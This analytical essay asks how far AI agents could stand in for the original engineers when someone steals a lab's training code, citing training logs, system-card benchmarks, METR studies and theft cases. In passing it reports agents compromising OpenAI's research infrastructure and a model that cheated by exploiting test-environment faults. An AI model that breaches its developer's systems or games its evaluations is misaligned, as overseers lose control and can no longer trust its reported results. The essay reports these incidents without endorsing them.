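Leading labs publish little about their training runs. One of the fullest public accounts is of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 992 Nvidia chips over about two months. Zhang, Roller and colleagues describe the run in *OPT* (2022), and Meta also published the team's logbook. The run was small by current standards, but the team was in a position somewhat like a thief's. It wanted a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 and largely followed OpenAI's published settings, but it didn't have the people who had trained GPT-3.

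Before a large run, researchers usually test changes on small models. They train models of several sizes with the old recipe and the new one, plot how the loss falls as computing increases, and extend both curves to the size they want. Some changes help small models but hurt large ones. For example, the old recipe might reach a loss of 3.00 with one unit of computing, and each tenfold increase in computing might multiply that loss by 0.90. The new recipe might start lower, at 2.90, but have its loss multiplied by 0.92 each time. At ten units, the new recipe still has the lower loss, 2.67 against 2.70. At a hundred units, its loss is higher, 2.45 against 2.43, and the gap then widens.

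An agent can easily do this arithmetic. It is harder to decide whether a lead's fall from 0.10 to 0.03 is a trend or noise, and whether a test at a third size is worth the money. A stolen repository contains settings that have already passed such tests, so a thief could skip many of them. But different chips may force changes to those settings, and somebody would then have to make the same kinds of judgements about the new ones.

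People have to read the training curves during the main run. The loss of OPT-175B shot up several times, and the team found that the run could recover if they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. They had to choose the checkpoint carefully, because a late one might already be damaged and an early one would lose useful training. They noticed that before the loss shot up, the outputs of the model's last layer grew and a scaling factor that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero collapsed. So they restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs shrank. They also tried a simpler method of updating the model, but progress stalled and they switched back.

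The team learned this rule during the run and could then write it down, so an agent could apply it today. But a different model on different chips may fail in a way that no existing rule covers, and somebody then has to notice the new warning signs.

Hardware faults interrupted OPT-175B even more often. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of them, and replaced more than 100 machines. Each time, they paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed suspect machines and resumed from the last checkpoint. Two years later Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions to that run in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Only three needed significant work by people, and software handled the rest. Much of what engineers had done by hand in 2022 had become code that a thief could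 steal, although this kind of code depends heavily on the cluster it was written for.

A thief would find it hard to test the fault-handling code on a small scale. If interruptions came at the same rate per chip as in the Llama 3 run, a thousand chips would be interrupted about every two days, but four chips only about every seventeen months. Engineers can imitate some faults by switching off a machine, but it is harder to imitate a chip that keeps running and returns slightly wrong numbers.

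Somebody also has to decide whether to stop a training run that looks slightly wrong. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 4,000 chips cost $192,000 a day, so waiting three more days to be sure costs nearly $600,000. Stopping too readily also wastes money.

Labs sometimes stop training for reasons unrelated to the curves. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on Astra-class models for security reasons. The number of chips working on them fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop with other work. A lab with many projects can therefore stop one run and keep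 most of the freed chips busy, whereas a thief with one cluster and one run would leave the chips idle.

Serving a finished model takes judgement too, but mistakes are easier to correct. Engineers decide, for example, how many users' requests the chips should process together. Larger groups use the chips more efficiently but make each user wait longer. A bad choice shows up within minutes as slow replies or high costs, and engineers can reverse it.

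### OpenAI's tests on its own research problems

The most direct evidence on debugging comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41). OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model is better than its predecessor at searching large codebases, inspecting experiments and finding likely causes of failure. The score is below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so current agents may do better.

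A thief's engineers would face bugs like these, which come from private code, so the result is evidence for the stand-in view. But in most of the tasks, somebody had already established that there was a bug. The newcomer in the imagined repository sees a training loss slightly higher than in an old log and doesn't know whether that is a bug or ordinary variation. Six of OpenAI's tasks come closer to this problem, because the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. The text of OpenAI's card gives no separate score for those six.

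The nine unsolved bugs could also account for most of the work. If each of the 32 solved bugs would have taken a researcher half a day and each unsolved one would take four days, the agent has saved 16 days of work and left 36.

In another test, KernelGen 1P, the model has to write a kernel for chips that OpenAI designed. The kernel must produce correct results and run faster than a baseline. OpenAI supplies reference material, a program for measuring speed, and tests. It also guards against cheating, such as doing the work on an ordinary processor or tampering with the measurement. OpenAI reports that Astra performs strongly.

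This partly fills a gap in the published ports, which changed the programming language but not the hardware. A model has probably seen far less about OpenAI's chips in training than about Nvidia's, so it has to learn from the material supplied. Patel's point that a thief would have to rewrite code for different chips is therefore weaker than it was in 2024. It still applies to how work is divided among thousands of chips, which a test of single kernels barely measures.

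NanoGPT, the third test, is about training itself. The model gets one Nvidia H100 chip and the code for training a small language model, and has to reach a target quality in as little time as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

The score is the percentage by which a solution cuts the original time, so cutting an hour to 15 minutes would score 75%. The best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, but OpenAI warns that the task "does not demonstrate the ability to design, derisk, and operate" training runs at frontier scale. An agent working on one chip can quickly test one setting after another, which nobody can do on a run that takes two months and thousands of chips.

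A fourth test shows a weakness in judgement more clearly. In PostTrainBench Lite, a model has five hours and one H100 to improve a small open-weight model at a given task, and must choose the data and training method itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper model Terra beat earlier models but often relied on a narrow set of strategies. With more time to think, models sometimes tuned their work too closely to the test, which OpenAI calls a poor research decision, even though the code worked. A thief who told an agent to lower the training loss might likewise get a lower loss but a worse model.

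### The tests OpenAI dropped

OpenAI introduced these tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and dropped two older ones. One was Monorepo-Bench, which uses OpenAI's internal repository. Models had come close to the top score, so the test could no longer measure differences between them. The other was OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI reviewed the problems and found that some were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

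GPT-5 scored about 2% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A in 2025, which defenders of the judgement view could have cited as evidence that agents were hopeless at a lab's hardest problems. The impossible problems among the benchmark's 20 don't account for that score. If half were impossible, GPT-5 would have solved about 4% of the rest. For its score to rise to 40%, 19 would have to be impossible. So GPT-5 was weak at this kind of work. But without knowing how many problems were solvable, nobody can tell how close later models came to the best possible score. The 78% score comes from a different set of problems, so it doesn't show that agents improved from 2% to 78% in a year.

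OpenAI doesn't explain why some of the problems were impossible. If the answers depended on a log, a machine or a conversation that the test left out, those problems were good examples of author-dependence. Dropping them makes the test fairer to the models but less informative about thieves, who would also lack those things. RepoProbe has the same limitation, because Yang and colleagues removed questions that nobody could answer from the code.

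### How often agents finish researchers' tasks

OpenAI has also estimated how often agents succeed at the work its researchers actually give them. OpenAI published the latest estimates in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

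| Task | Period | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| The same | October | 46% |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| The same | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due only to better models. Someone who has learned which tasks an agent can do will get a higher success rate from the same agent.

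The 79% for monitoring comes closest to measuring the judgement that a large run requires, but it may be less impressive than it looks, because most of the time nothing is wrong with a run. If a run had trouble on ten nights out of a hundred, an agent that reported every night that all was well would be right 90% of the time and miss every problem. OpenAI's agents are surely more useful than that, since researchers keep using them for monitoring. But the overall rate doesn't show how often they catch a rare failure early or raise a false alarm. Noticing a problem is also easier than deciding what to do about it, and OpenAI wrote in September that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

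The 25% for serving code is low compared with the success of the Bun port, but the two tasks differ. Bun's agents could find their errors using more than a million checks. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, so an engineer may reject a working version that uses chips inefficiently, though a thief might accept it. A thief may not need to write this code at all, because there are public programs for serving models, and Mistral keeps its own copies of some.

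#### How OpenAI estimated success

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge each task by looking for evidence of what had happened, and left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. It also estimated how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the details may differ.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result a good deal. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. Work that depends on judgement is more likely to have an uncertain outcome, because it may take weeks to find out whether a decision was right. So the estimates are probably more informative about tasks with clear results than about the decisions made during a long training run.

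Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the figures from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks. Those forecasts gave the best models in September an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person nearly 27 hours. Naam's estimates from the companies' own data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Part of the gap could come from researchers asking for the impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would reach only 80%. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to use scores on tidy benchmarks to predict how agents would cope with a thief's training run.

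A thief would usually have some engineers, who might be able to finish tasks that an agent can't finish alone. If a thief's project consisted of 100 tasks of two to four hours each, agents with October's success rate would finish 46 and leave 54 for people to finish. OpenAI's researchers can finish such tasks because they know what the result should look like.

#### What OpenAI's researchers think

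OpenAI also asked its researchers about agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

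In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This suggests that agents might help a thief who is short of staff. But the result doesn't show whether they could help a team with no experienced people, because respondents would have kept the other 60% of their team.

Using more agents doesn't necessarily lead to more experiments. In a forum comment on OpenAI's charts, Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) points out that researchers' use of agents had risen about 900% since July while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Limited computing power could explain this, or researchers may have been running larger experiments. Either way, a thief can't make up for a shortage of chips by running more agents.

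### Choosing experiments

A thief who can't ask a lab why it chose a setting can run experiments to find out. The cost depends on skill at choosing experiments, which researchers call taste.

METR has tested models on related kinds of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's older collection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly but were weaker at judgement than at coding. When asked to design new tests of AI models, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

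Newsroom America also gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. Frontier training runs have both problems. Each run takes weeks, is very expensive and gives one result, so a model can't practise on thousands of them as it can on programming problems. It can practise on small runs, and newer models have done better on NanoGPT, but it is unknown whether the skill carries over to large runs. For now, a thief could probably rely on an agent to choose a learning rate for new chips by training a series of small models, since each one gives a clear result. It would be riskier to let the agent decide whether a small rise in loss during a long run matters, because it might keep lowering the learning rate when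 the cause is a faulty chip.

### What an outsider could count on

OpenAI's results come from agents supported by OpenAI's tools and people. How well an outsider could expect similar agents to perform depends on whether the task also needs those tools or people.

| Task | What OpenAI's agents had | What a thief would have |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing research bugs | OpenAI's code and experiments | The stolen code and the thief's own experiments |
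| Writing kernels | The chips, reference material and tests | The same, if the thief's chips have good documentation |
| Speeding up a small training run | One H100 and the training code | The same |
| Monitoring training runs | OpenAI's own runs, with its researchers on hand | A first run with little to compare it with |
| Writing serving code | OpenAI's serving systems | The stolen code and public serving programs |

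The small training run result applies best to outsiders, because anyone with one chip and a capable agent can repeat it. However, OpenAI warns against treating that test as evidence about frontier runs. The monitoring results are the best evidence about frontier runs, but an outsider would probably do worse at monitoring. The debugging and kernel results fall between these two. An agent that can find 32 of 41 bugs in OpenAI's experiments should find many bugs in a thief's copy of the same code, if the thief can get the experiments to run.

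Old training logs are most useful for monitoring, because they show how often the loss spiked and recovered in earlier runs. A thief without them can generate new logs by training small models with the stolen code, which would show what normal training looks like at that size. Larger runs may behave differently, so the thief would have to work up to full size in stages and pay for the training at each stage.

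Many faults appear only on a cluster, so a thief would probably need several thousand chips to learn how they fail, however good the AI agents were. A thief who had the chips could learn this by using them, as Meta's team did, and agents could speed up the process by searching logs and testing machines around the clock.

Staff are the hardest to assess, because nearly all the evidence comes from companies that have them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck had yet appeared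 that would stop the pace from rising. This counts somewhat against the judgement view, because if agents could do only the routine work, the decisions they left to people should have started to hold Anthropic back. But those people were some of the most experienced in the field. The Rundown AI cites a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use, a decision that someone on a thief's team might not know how to make.

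Inexperienced staff are also easier to mislead. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated unusually often, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment. According to OpenAI, METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. An experienced researcher suspects a measurement error when a result is surprisingly good, but a newcomer might believe the result and start a training run on thousands of chips.

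OPT-175B shows that people can acquire the missing judgement without help from its original owners. Meta's team had no modern agents, but it finished a model roughly comparable to GPT-3 by restarting training, watching for warning signs and dropping ideas that failed. So the fourth premise of the judgement view, that a thief can't get this judgement quickly from agents, staff or experiments, looks too strong for a rival that already trains large models. Such a rival might lose some weeks and some millions of dollars' worth of computing to mistakes. A group that had never trained a large model would have to rely on agents for the decisions where there is the least evidence that agents are reliable.

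Some of a lab's judgement may already be written down. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, the redacted evidence contained useful know-how in a form that a competitor could read. A thief would get that know-how only if it was also in the repository.

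## What a lab's repository records now that AI agents work in it

Because coding agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, a lab gets better work from them if it writes down the conventions, decisions and procedures that staff used to keep in their heads. The most convenient place for these notes is the repository, where a thief can copy them along with the code. Labs that rely on agents may therefore be gradually making their code less dependent on its authors. This argument would fail if labs keep their notes elsewhere, if the notes don't help much, or if the most valuable knowledge is the kind nobody writes down.

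### Agent instruction files

Many of these notes are in agent instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's agent, CLAUDE.md. The file normally sits at the top of the repository, and the harness adds its text to the model's input when a session starts. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 60,000 public repositories with one. In the paper's own sample, the files ranged from 24 to about 2,000 words.

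For the imagined training repository with the two data loaders, an invented file might look like this:

```
# AGENTS.md

Where to look
- docs/map.md describes the main directories.

A lab's repository can now include testing instructions for AI agents. For example, it might record that "make quick" trains a tiny model on 4 chips in 6 minutes, and that agents shouldn't run "make all" because it needs 256 chips and takes 9 hours.

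A lab's repository can now include rules for the AI agents that work in it. For example, a rules file might require agents to use `stream_loader` and reserve `old_loader` for repeating old runs. It might explain that `CHIPS_PER_MACHINE = 8` describes the lab's hardware and `HEAD_GROUPS = 8` belongs to the model, so agents must never merge the two. It might also record that the lab changed its communication library, with a reference to `docs/comm.md`.

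When a run looks wrong
- Identical runs can differ by 0.004 in loss after a day.
- If the loss jumps, ask the run's owner before restarting.
```

With this file and the document on the communication library, the newcomer could answer four of the five questions from the earlier example without asking an author. On the fifth, whether to go back to a checkpoint when the loss jumps, the file only refers the reader to a person the thief can't ask.

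The file would also go out of date when the thief moved the code to other hardware. If the new machines had four chips each, the rule about the number 8 would be wrong, and an agent might follow it anyway.

### How a team at OpenAI kept its knowledge in files

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that started a new software product in an empty repository in August 2025, with a rule that people would write none of the code. The engineers spent their time on harness engineering, which means designing the documents, tools and automatic checks that surround an agent. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work, and Lopopolo estimates that it took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

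The team first put all its guidance in one big AGENTS.md. The file took up space in the context window that the agent needed for the task, and it had so many rules that none stood out. It also went out of date quickly and was hard to check automatically. The team cut it to about a hundred lines, mostly pointers to a folder that holds design documents, product specifications, notes on reliability and a list of known shortcomings. For larger jobs, the agent follows a written plan and keeps a log of progress and decisions, which stays in the repository afterward.

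Lopopolo writes that anything the agent can't access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist". If the team agrees on a design in a chat thread, the agent lacks that information, as would someone who joins the company three months later. A thief's agent would be in much the same position. When Codex fails, the engineers ask what was missing and have Codex add it to the repository. After months of this, they have probably filled many of the gaps that would have slowed an outsider.

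Some of the knowledge is in programs. OpenAI's team divided each part of the product into layers, and automatic checks reject code that depends on the wrong layer. The error messages explain how to fix the fault. A thief's agent that ignored the layers would get these messages too, whereas group B could ignore the structure of Naur's compiler because nothing in the compiler enforced it.

The team also made it possible to start a separate copy of the product for each change, with its own logs and performance measurements. The scripts for this are probably in the repository, which would make it much easier for a thief to rebuild the environment.

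It is unclear how much of this applies to a lab's training code. The team could design its product for agents from the start, whereas a training system may have grown over many years, and nobody can start a separate copy of a large cluster for each change. Lopopolo warns against assuming that other repositories would get the same results without similar investment, and doesn't know how well a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the article, adds that trying to make developers' experience explicit "can only go so far".

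A lab can also give its agents access to records where they are already kept. Plumb quotes security researchers who point out that people can connect Codex to their chat and email. A lab that does this has less reason to copy the conclusions of a chat thread into a file, so a thief with only the repository would get less. A thief who took over an employee's account might get the chat threads as well.

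### Whether instruction files help agents

Gloaguen and colleagues tested instruction files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had none. Four agents attempted the tasks without a file, with an agent-generated one and, where one existed, with the developers' file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average. Generated files lowered it by 2% on the lesser-known projects and 0.5% on the well-known ones. All three differences could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of file made the agents about a fifth more expensive to run.

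The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the repository's layout did not help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could find those files by searching.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found similar results in 288 runs. Claude Code succeeded 53% of the time without the file and 56% with it, and Codex 59% without it and 57% with it. The experiment had only 17 tasks, and by Khatri's calculation it would have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points more than 40% of the time. Khatri also examined runs in which an agent had nearly succeeded, and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. In one task, for example, the program needed to renew a login token before it expired, but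 the agent's code waited for a failure and then tried again. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but it could also count as missing knowledge, since a colleague could have corrected it in one sentence.

If instruction files make no difference, a thief gains little by stealing them. But the same result suggests that agents can do many ordinary tasks without knowing much of what the owners know. The tasks in these experiments were well suited to being done without help from the code's authors. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite vague requests as precise ones, and Khatri left out tasks that needed outside services. These choices make the tests more reliable, but they also remove many of the reasons for asking the code's authors for help.

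#### Time saved

Some instruction files save agents time. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the median task took 70 seconds with an AGENTS.md and 99 without. Khatri found a saving in one project whose file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its instructions, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished 23% sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving.

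These savings are hard to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. Khatri suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed because they tested agents from different companies, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude Code. The content of the files may matter more. A warning that prevents a slow mistake can save far more work than reading it adds, while a long description may only give the agent more to read. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which kinds of instruction affect the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing each file on the repository's own tasks before keeping it.

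A warning is worth most when the mistake it prevents is expensive, such as a failed day on thousands of chips.

#### Meta's data pipeline

Meta (2026) describes a private data-processing pipeline of more than 4,100 files in three languages, which is probably more like a lab's code than the Python projects are. Agents working on it often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong. For example, two configuration modes used different field names for the same operation, and swapping the names produced wrong output without an error message. Meta then had a group of agents read every file and write 59 short guides. The guides contain more than 50 hidden rules of this kind, which Meta says no one had written down before. In a preliminary trial of six tasks, agents with the guides made about 40% fewer tool calls.

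Meta argues that academic researchers found generated files unhelpful because the tests used projects that models already knew from training. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested lesser-known projects, and the generated files did no better there. Meta's pipeline may still be much less familiar to a model than any ordinary Python project. Six tasks are too few to settle the question, and Meta doesn't report whether the agents succeeded more often.

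Meta says that this knowledge had existed only in engineers' heads, yet the agents found it by reading the code and its comments. A thief's agents could do the same with a stolen copy. If so, a lab that writes such guides saves the thief some computing but reveals little that the code doesn't already contain. Meta doesn't say how many hidden rules its engineers knew but the agents missed. A thief could learn those only by asking someone who wrote the code or by running an experiment.

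The guides also need maintenance. Meta considers outdated guidance worse than none, and its agents check and repair the guides every few weeks. A thief who ports the code would have to maintain the guides too.

### Code written mostly by AI

Agents now write most of the new code at several leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier claimed 90%, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of some teams, while the average for merged code across the company was more like 50%.

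The share of Google's new code that is written by AI and reviewed by engineers rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, who submitted 49 changes in two days, all written by Claude, and an OpenAI researcher who had also stopped writing code.

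A lab's repository also contains older code that people wrote, but newer code accumulates quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer merges as much in three months as in two years at the 2024 pace. Anthropic cautions that lines of code are an imperfect measure of productivity.

#### Whether the owner still understands it

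If nobody at the lab understands the full design, the code might already be dead by Naur's definition, even at the lab. The lab and a thief are then closer to equal, because both would have the same files and could ask an agent the same questions.

There are some signs that engineers know less about their code when AI writes it. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Engineers on Lopopolo's team may review changes but don't have to. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that people who hand the coding to AI learn less about the libraries it uses.

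Agents can also do some of the work that used to require long familiarity with a codebase. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 repairs to Anthropic's code, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Repairing other people's code is slow, and people find it hard to keep so much unfamiliar material in mind.

A stolen codebase isn't necessarily more useful because the thief understands it as well as the owner does. If neither understands the code, changing it may be expensive for both. The thief's costs fall only if the files contain the missing knowledge or an agent can rebuild it.

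The people at a lab may also know why they wanted the code, even if they didn't write it. By Anthropic's account, Claude does not lead nearly three quarters of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). At OpenAI, high-level planning was only a tiny part of what researchers' agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026. The reasons for a research decision may therefore be in a conversation between two people, even when an agent wrote all the resulting code.

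#### What the owner can still do

The owner also has the systems the code runs on. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude examined the running jobs, tried one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. Claude seems to have needed very little help from anyone who knew the system, which supports the stand-in view, but it still needed access to the cluster.

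In a retrospective test, an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A newer model might catch more by reading the code, but a thief would still have to run the software to find many bugs.

Labs also have records of their agents' earlier sessions. Anthropic reviewed 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed newer models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, chosen because the researcher had made a good decision, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Records of these sessions include what people and agents tried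 before they found an answer, which the finished code may not show.

### Records outside the repository

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a lab's missing records an agent could rebuild, so the answers in this table are inferences from the evidence on reading, porting and training.

| What usually lies outside | Could an agent rebuild it? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private libraries that the build downloads | Partly from the code, then by experiment | The code shows what a library must do, and a public version may be good enough |
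| Settings of the live cluster | By experiment | The thief needs settings for a different cluster, so the original values may be of little use |
| Design discussions in chat and meetings | Partly from the code | The code and its history show what the team chose, but often not why |
| Logs of earlier training runs | By experiment | Small runs are cheap to repeat, but a full-size run costs about as much as the original |
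| Failed experiments | By experiment | The thief has to repeat failures without knowing which ones to avoid |
| Records of incidents on the cluster | By experiment | Many faults appear only on thousands of chips |
| Live internal services | Partly from the code, then by experiment | Code that calls a service shows what a substitute must do, but not how the original behaves under load |
| Training data | Partly from the code | An agent can collect public data again, but not private data that the lab bought or commissioned |
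| Model weights | By experiment | Training produces a new model, not an exact copy, and costs a great deal |
| Users' requests and complaints | Not at all | A thief who launches a service can collect new ones |
| Ideas and plans that staff never wrote down | Not at all | An agent may have good ideas of its own |

The records of failed experiments may be among the most useful to a rival lab. A repository mostly contains methods that worked, because researchers often delete the rest or never merge it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab tested 12 learning rates at $100,000 each and kept the best one. A thief who copies that setting gets the result of $1.2 million of experiments for free. But if the setting fails on the thief's chips, the thief must search again without knowing which of the other 11 nearly worked and which ruined the run. A decision log like those on Lopopolo's team could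 record those results in a few lines. Leading labs don't seem to have said whether they keep such logs with their training code.

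## Who steals code and which AI tools they can use

A repository seldom records failed experiments or plans. A lab that trains its own models can do without them because it can learn from its own failures. A thief who has never trained a model lacks that experience, and even an AI agent that explains the code perfectly can't supply the chips to run it.

| Thief | Skilled staff | Chips and data | AI tools |
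|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | People who already train large models | A large cluster and its own training data | Its own agents, often about as good as the victim's |
| State-backed lab | Many engineers, but perhaps few who have run the largest models | Possibly fewer chips, or a different make | Open-weight models, and often its own |
| Departing employee | One expert on part of the code | None, until an employer or investor provides them | Any agent on the market |
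| Criminal seller | People skilled at breaking in | None to speak of | Hosted agents, where the provider allows it, and open-weight models |

These are generalisations, and some thieves, such as an employee who steals for a rival, fit two rows. The last column varies least because nearly everybody can get some kind of coding agent. Thieves differ mostly in their staff and chips.

### Labs that already train models

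A rival lab probably has the least need for the people who wrote the stolen code, because it doesn't have to get that code running. It already has a training system that works on its own chips, and its engineers know how to operate a large run. They only need to find what the victim does better and try it in their own code, which spares them most of the rebuilding and porting. The remaining work is reading the code, which is what agents do best. If Dean is right that the most useful secrets fit into a few pages, there may not be much to read once somebody has found those pages.

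The rival's engineers can also answer many of the questions they would have asked the code's author by running tests on their own system. Suppose, with invented figures, that they test 20 unfamiliar settings on small models at $5,000 each. For $100,000, they learn which settings help on their chips, even if they never find out why the victim chose them.

But good engineers could do most of this before agents existed, only more slowly, so for the strongest rivals agents reduce an effort that was already modest. Agents may make more difference to an organisation that has chips, money and competent engineers but little experience of frontier training, because it would have to run much of the stolen system unchanged and have far more questions about it.

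A state-backed lab could be in either position. Some Chinese companies already train strong models and are in much the same position as any other rival, while a new national programme would start from further behind. Export controls make the work harder for both. OpenAI's kernel tests suggest that agents can help rewrite code for a different make of chip, but they can't make up for a shortage of chips. However, a state can assign hundreds of engineers to the job and doesn't need to make a profit.

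### Employees who leave with files

An employee who steals code often helped write it and can explain some of it. In a monorepo of several million lines, though, the employee may know only a small part well. An AI agent could be especially useful in this case, because the employee can correct its mistakes in the familiar part and use it to explore the rest.

In the Google case, software engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential documents in 2022 and 2023. They described the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he founded a company in China and, according to US prosecutors, told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

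Ding took the files before agents could do much with them, so the case doesn't test the stand-in view. It does count against one part of the judgement view, because Google had written down a good deal about running a large cluster, which is knowledge that is supposed to stay in people's heads. The case doesn't show whether those pages were enough. The verdict established that Ding stole the secrets and intended or knew that this would benefit China's government, but not that anybody built a working cluster from them, and there is no public sign that anybody did.

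Elon Musk's company xAI has made similar accusations, but as of February 2026 no court had found that anyone stole from it. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its Grok model, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets, including source code, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it didn't adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, such as using the allegedly stolen secrets, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

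OpenAI had its own frontier training system when Li accepted the job, so if any of xAI's code had reached OpenAI, nobody there would have needed to run xAI's whole system. That also makes it hard to prove that the code was used, because a company that copies one good setting into its own code may leave much less evidence than one that runs somebody else's program.

### Mistral's code for sale

Criminals have already offered for sale what they say is an AI lab's training code. In May 2026, Mistral was one of many victims of a self-spreading program that stole programmers' credentials through tampered software packages. Within days, a hacking group called TeamPCP offered Mistral's code for $25,000. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes a listing of about 450 repositories, or five gigabytes, supposedly covering training, fine-tuning,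 benchmarking and serving. The group said it would sell to only one buyer and publish everything if nobody bought it within a week.

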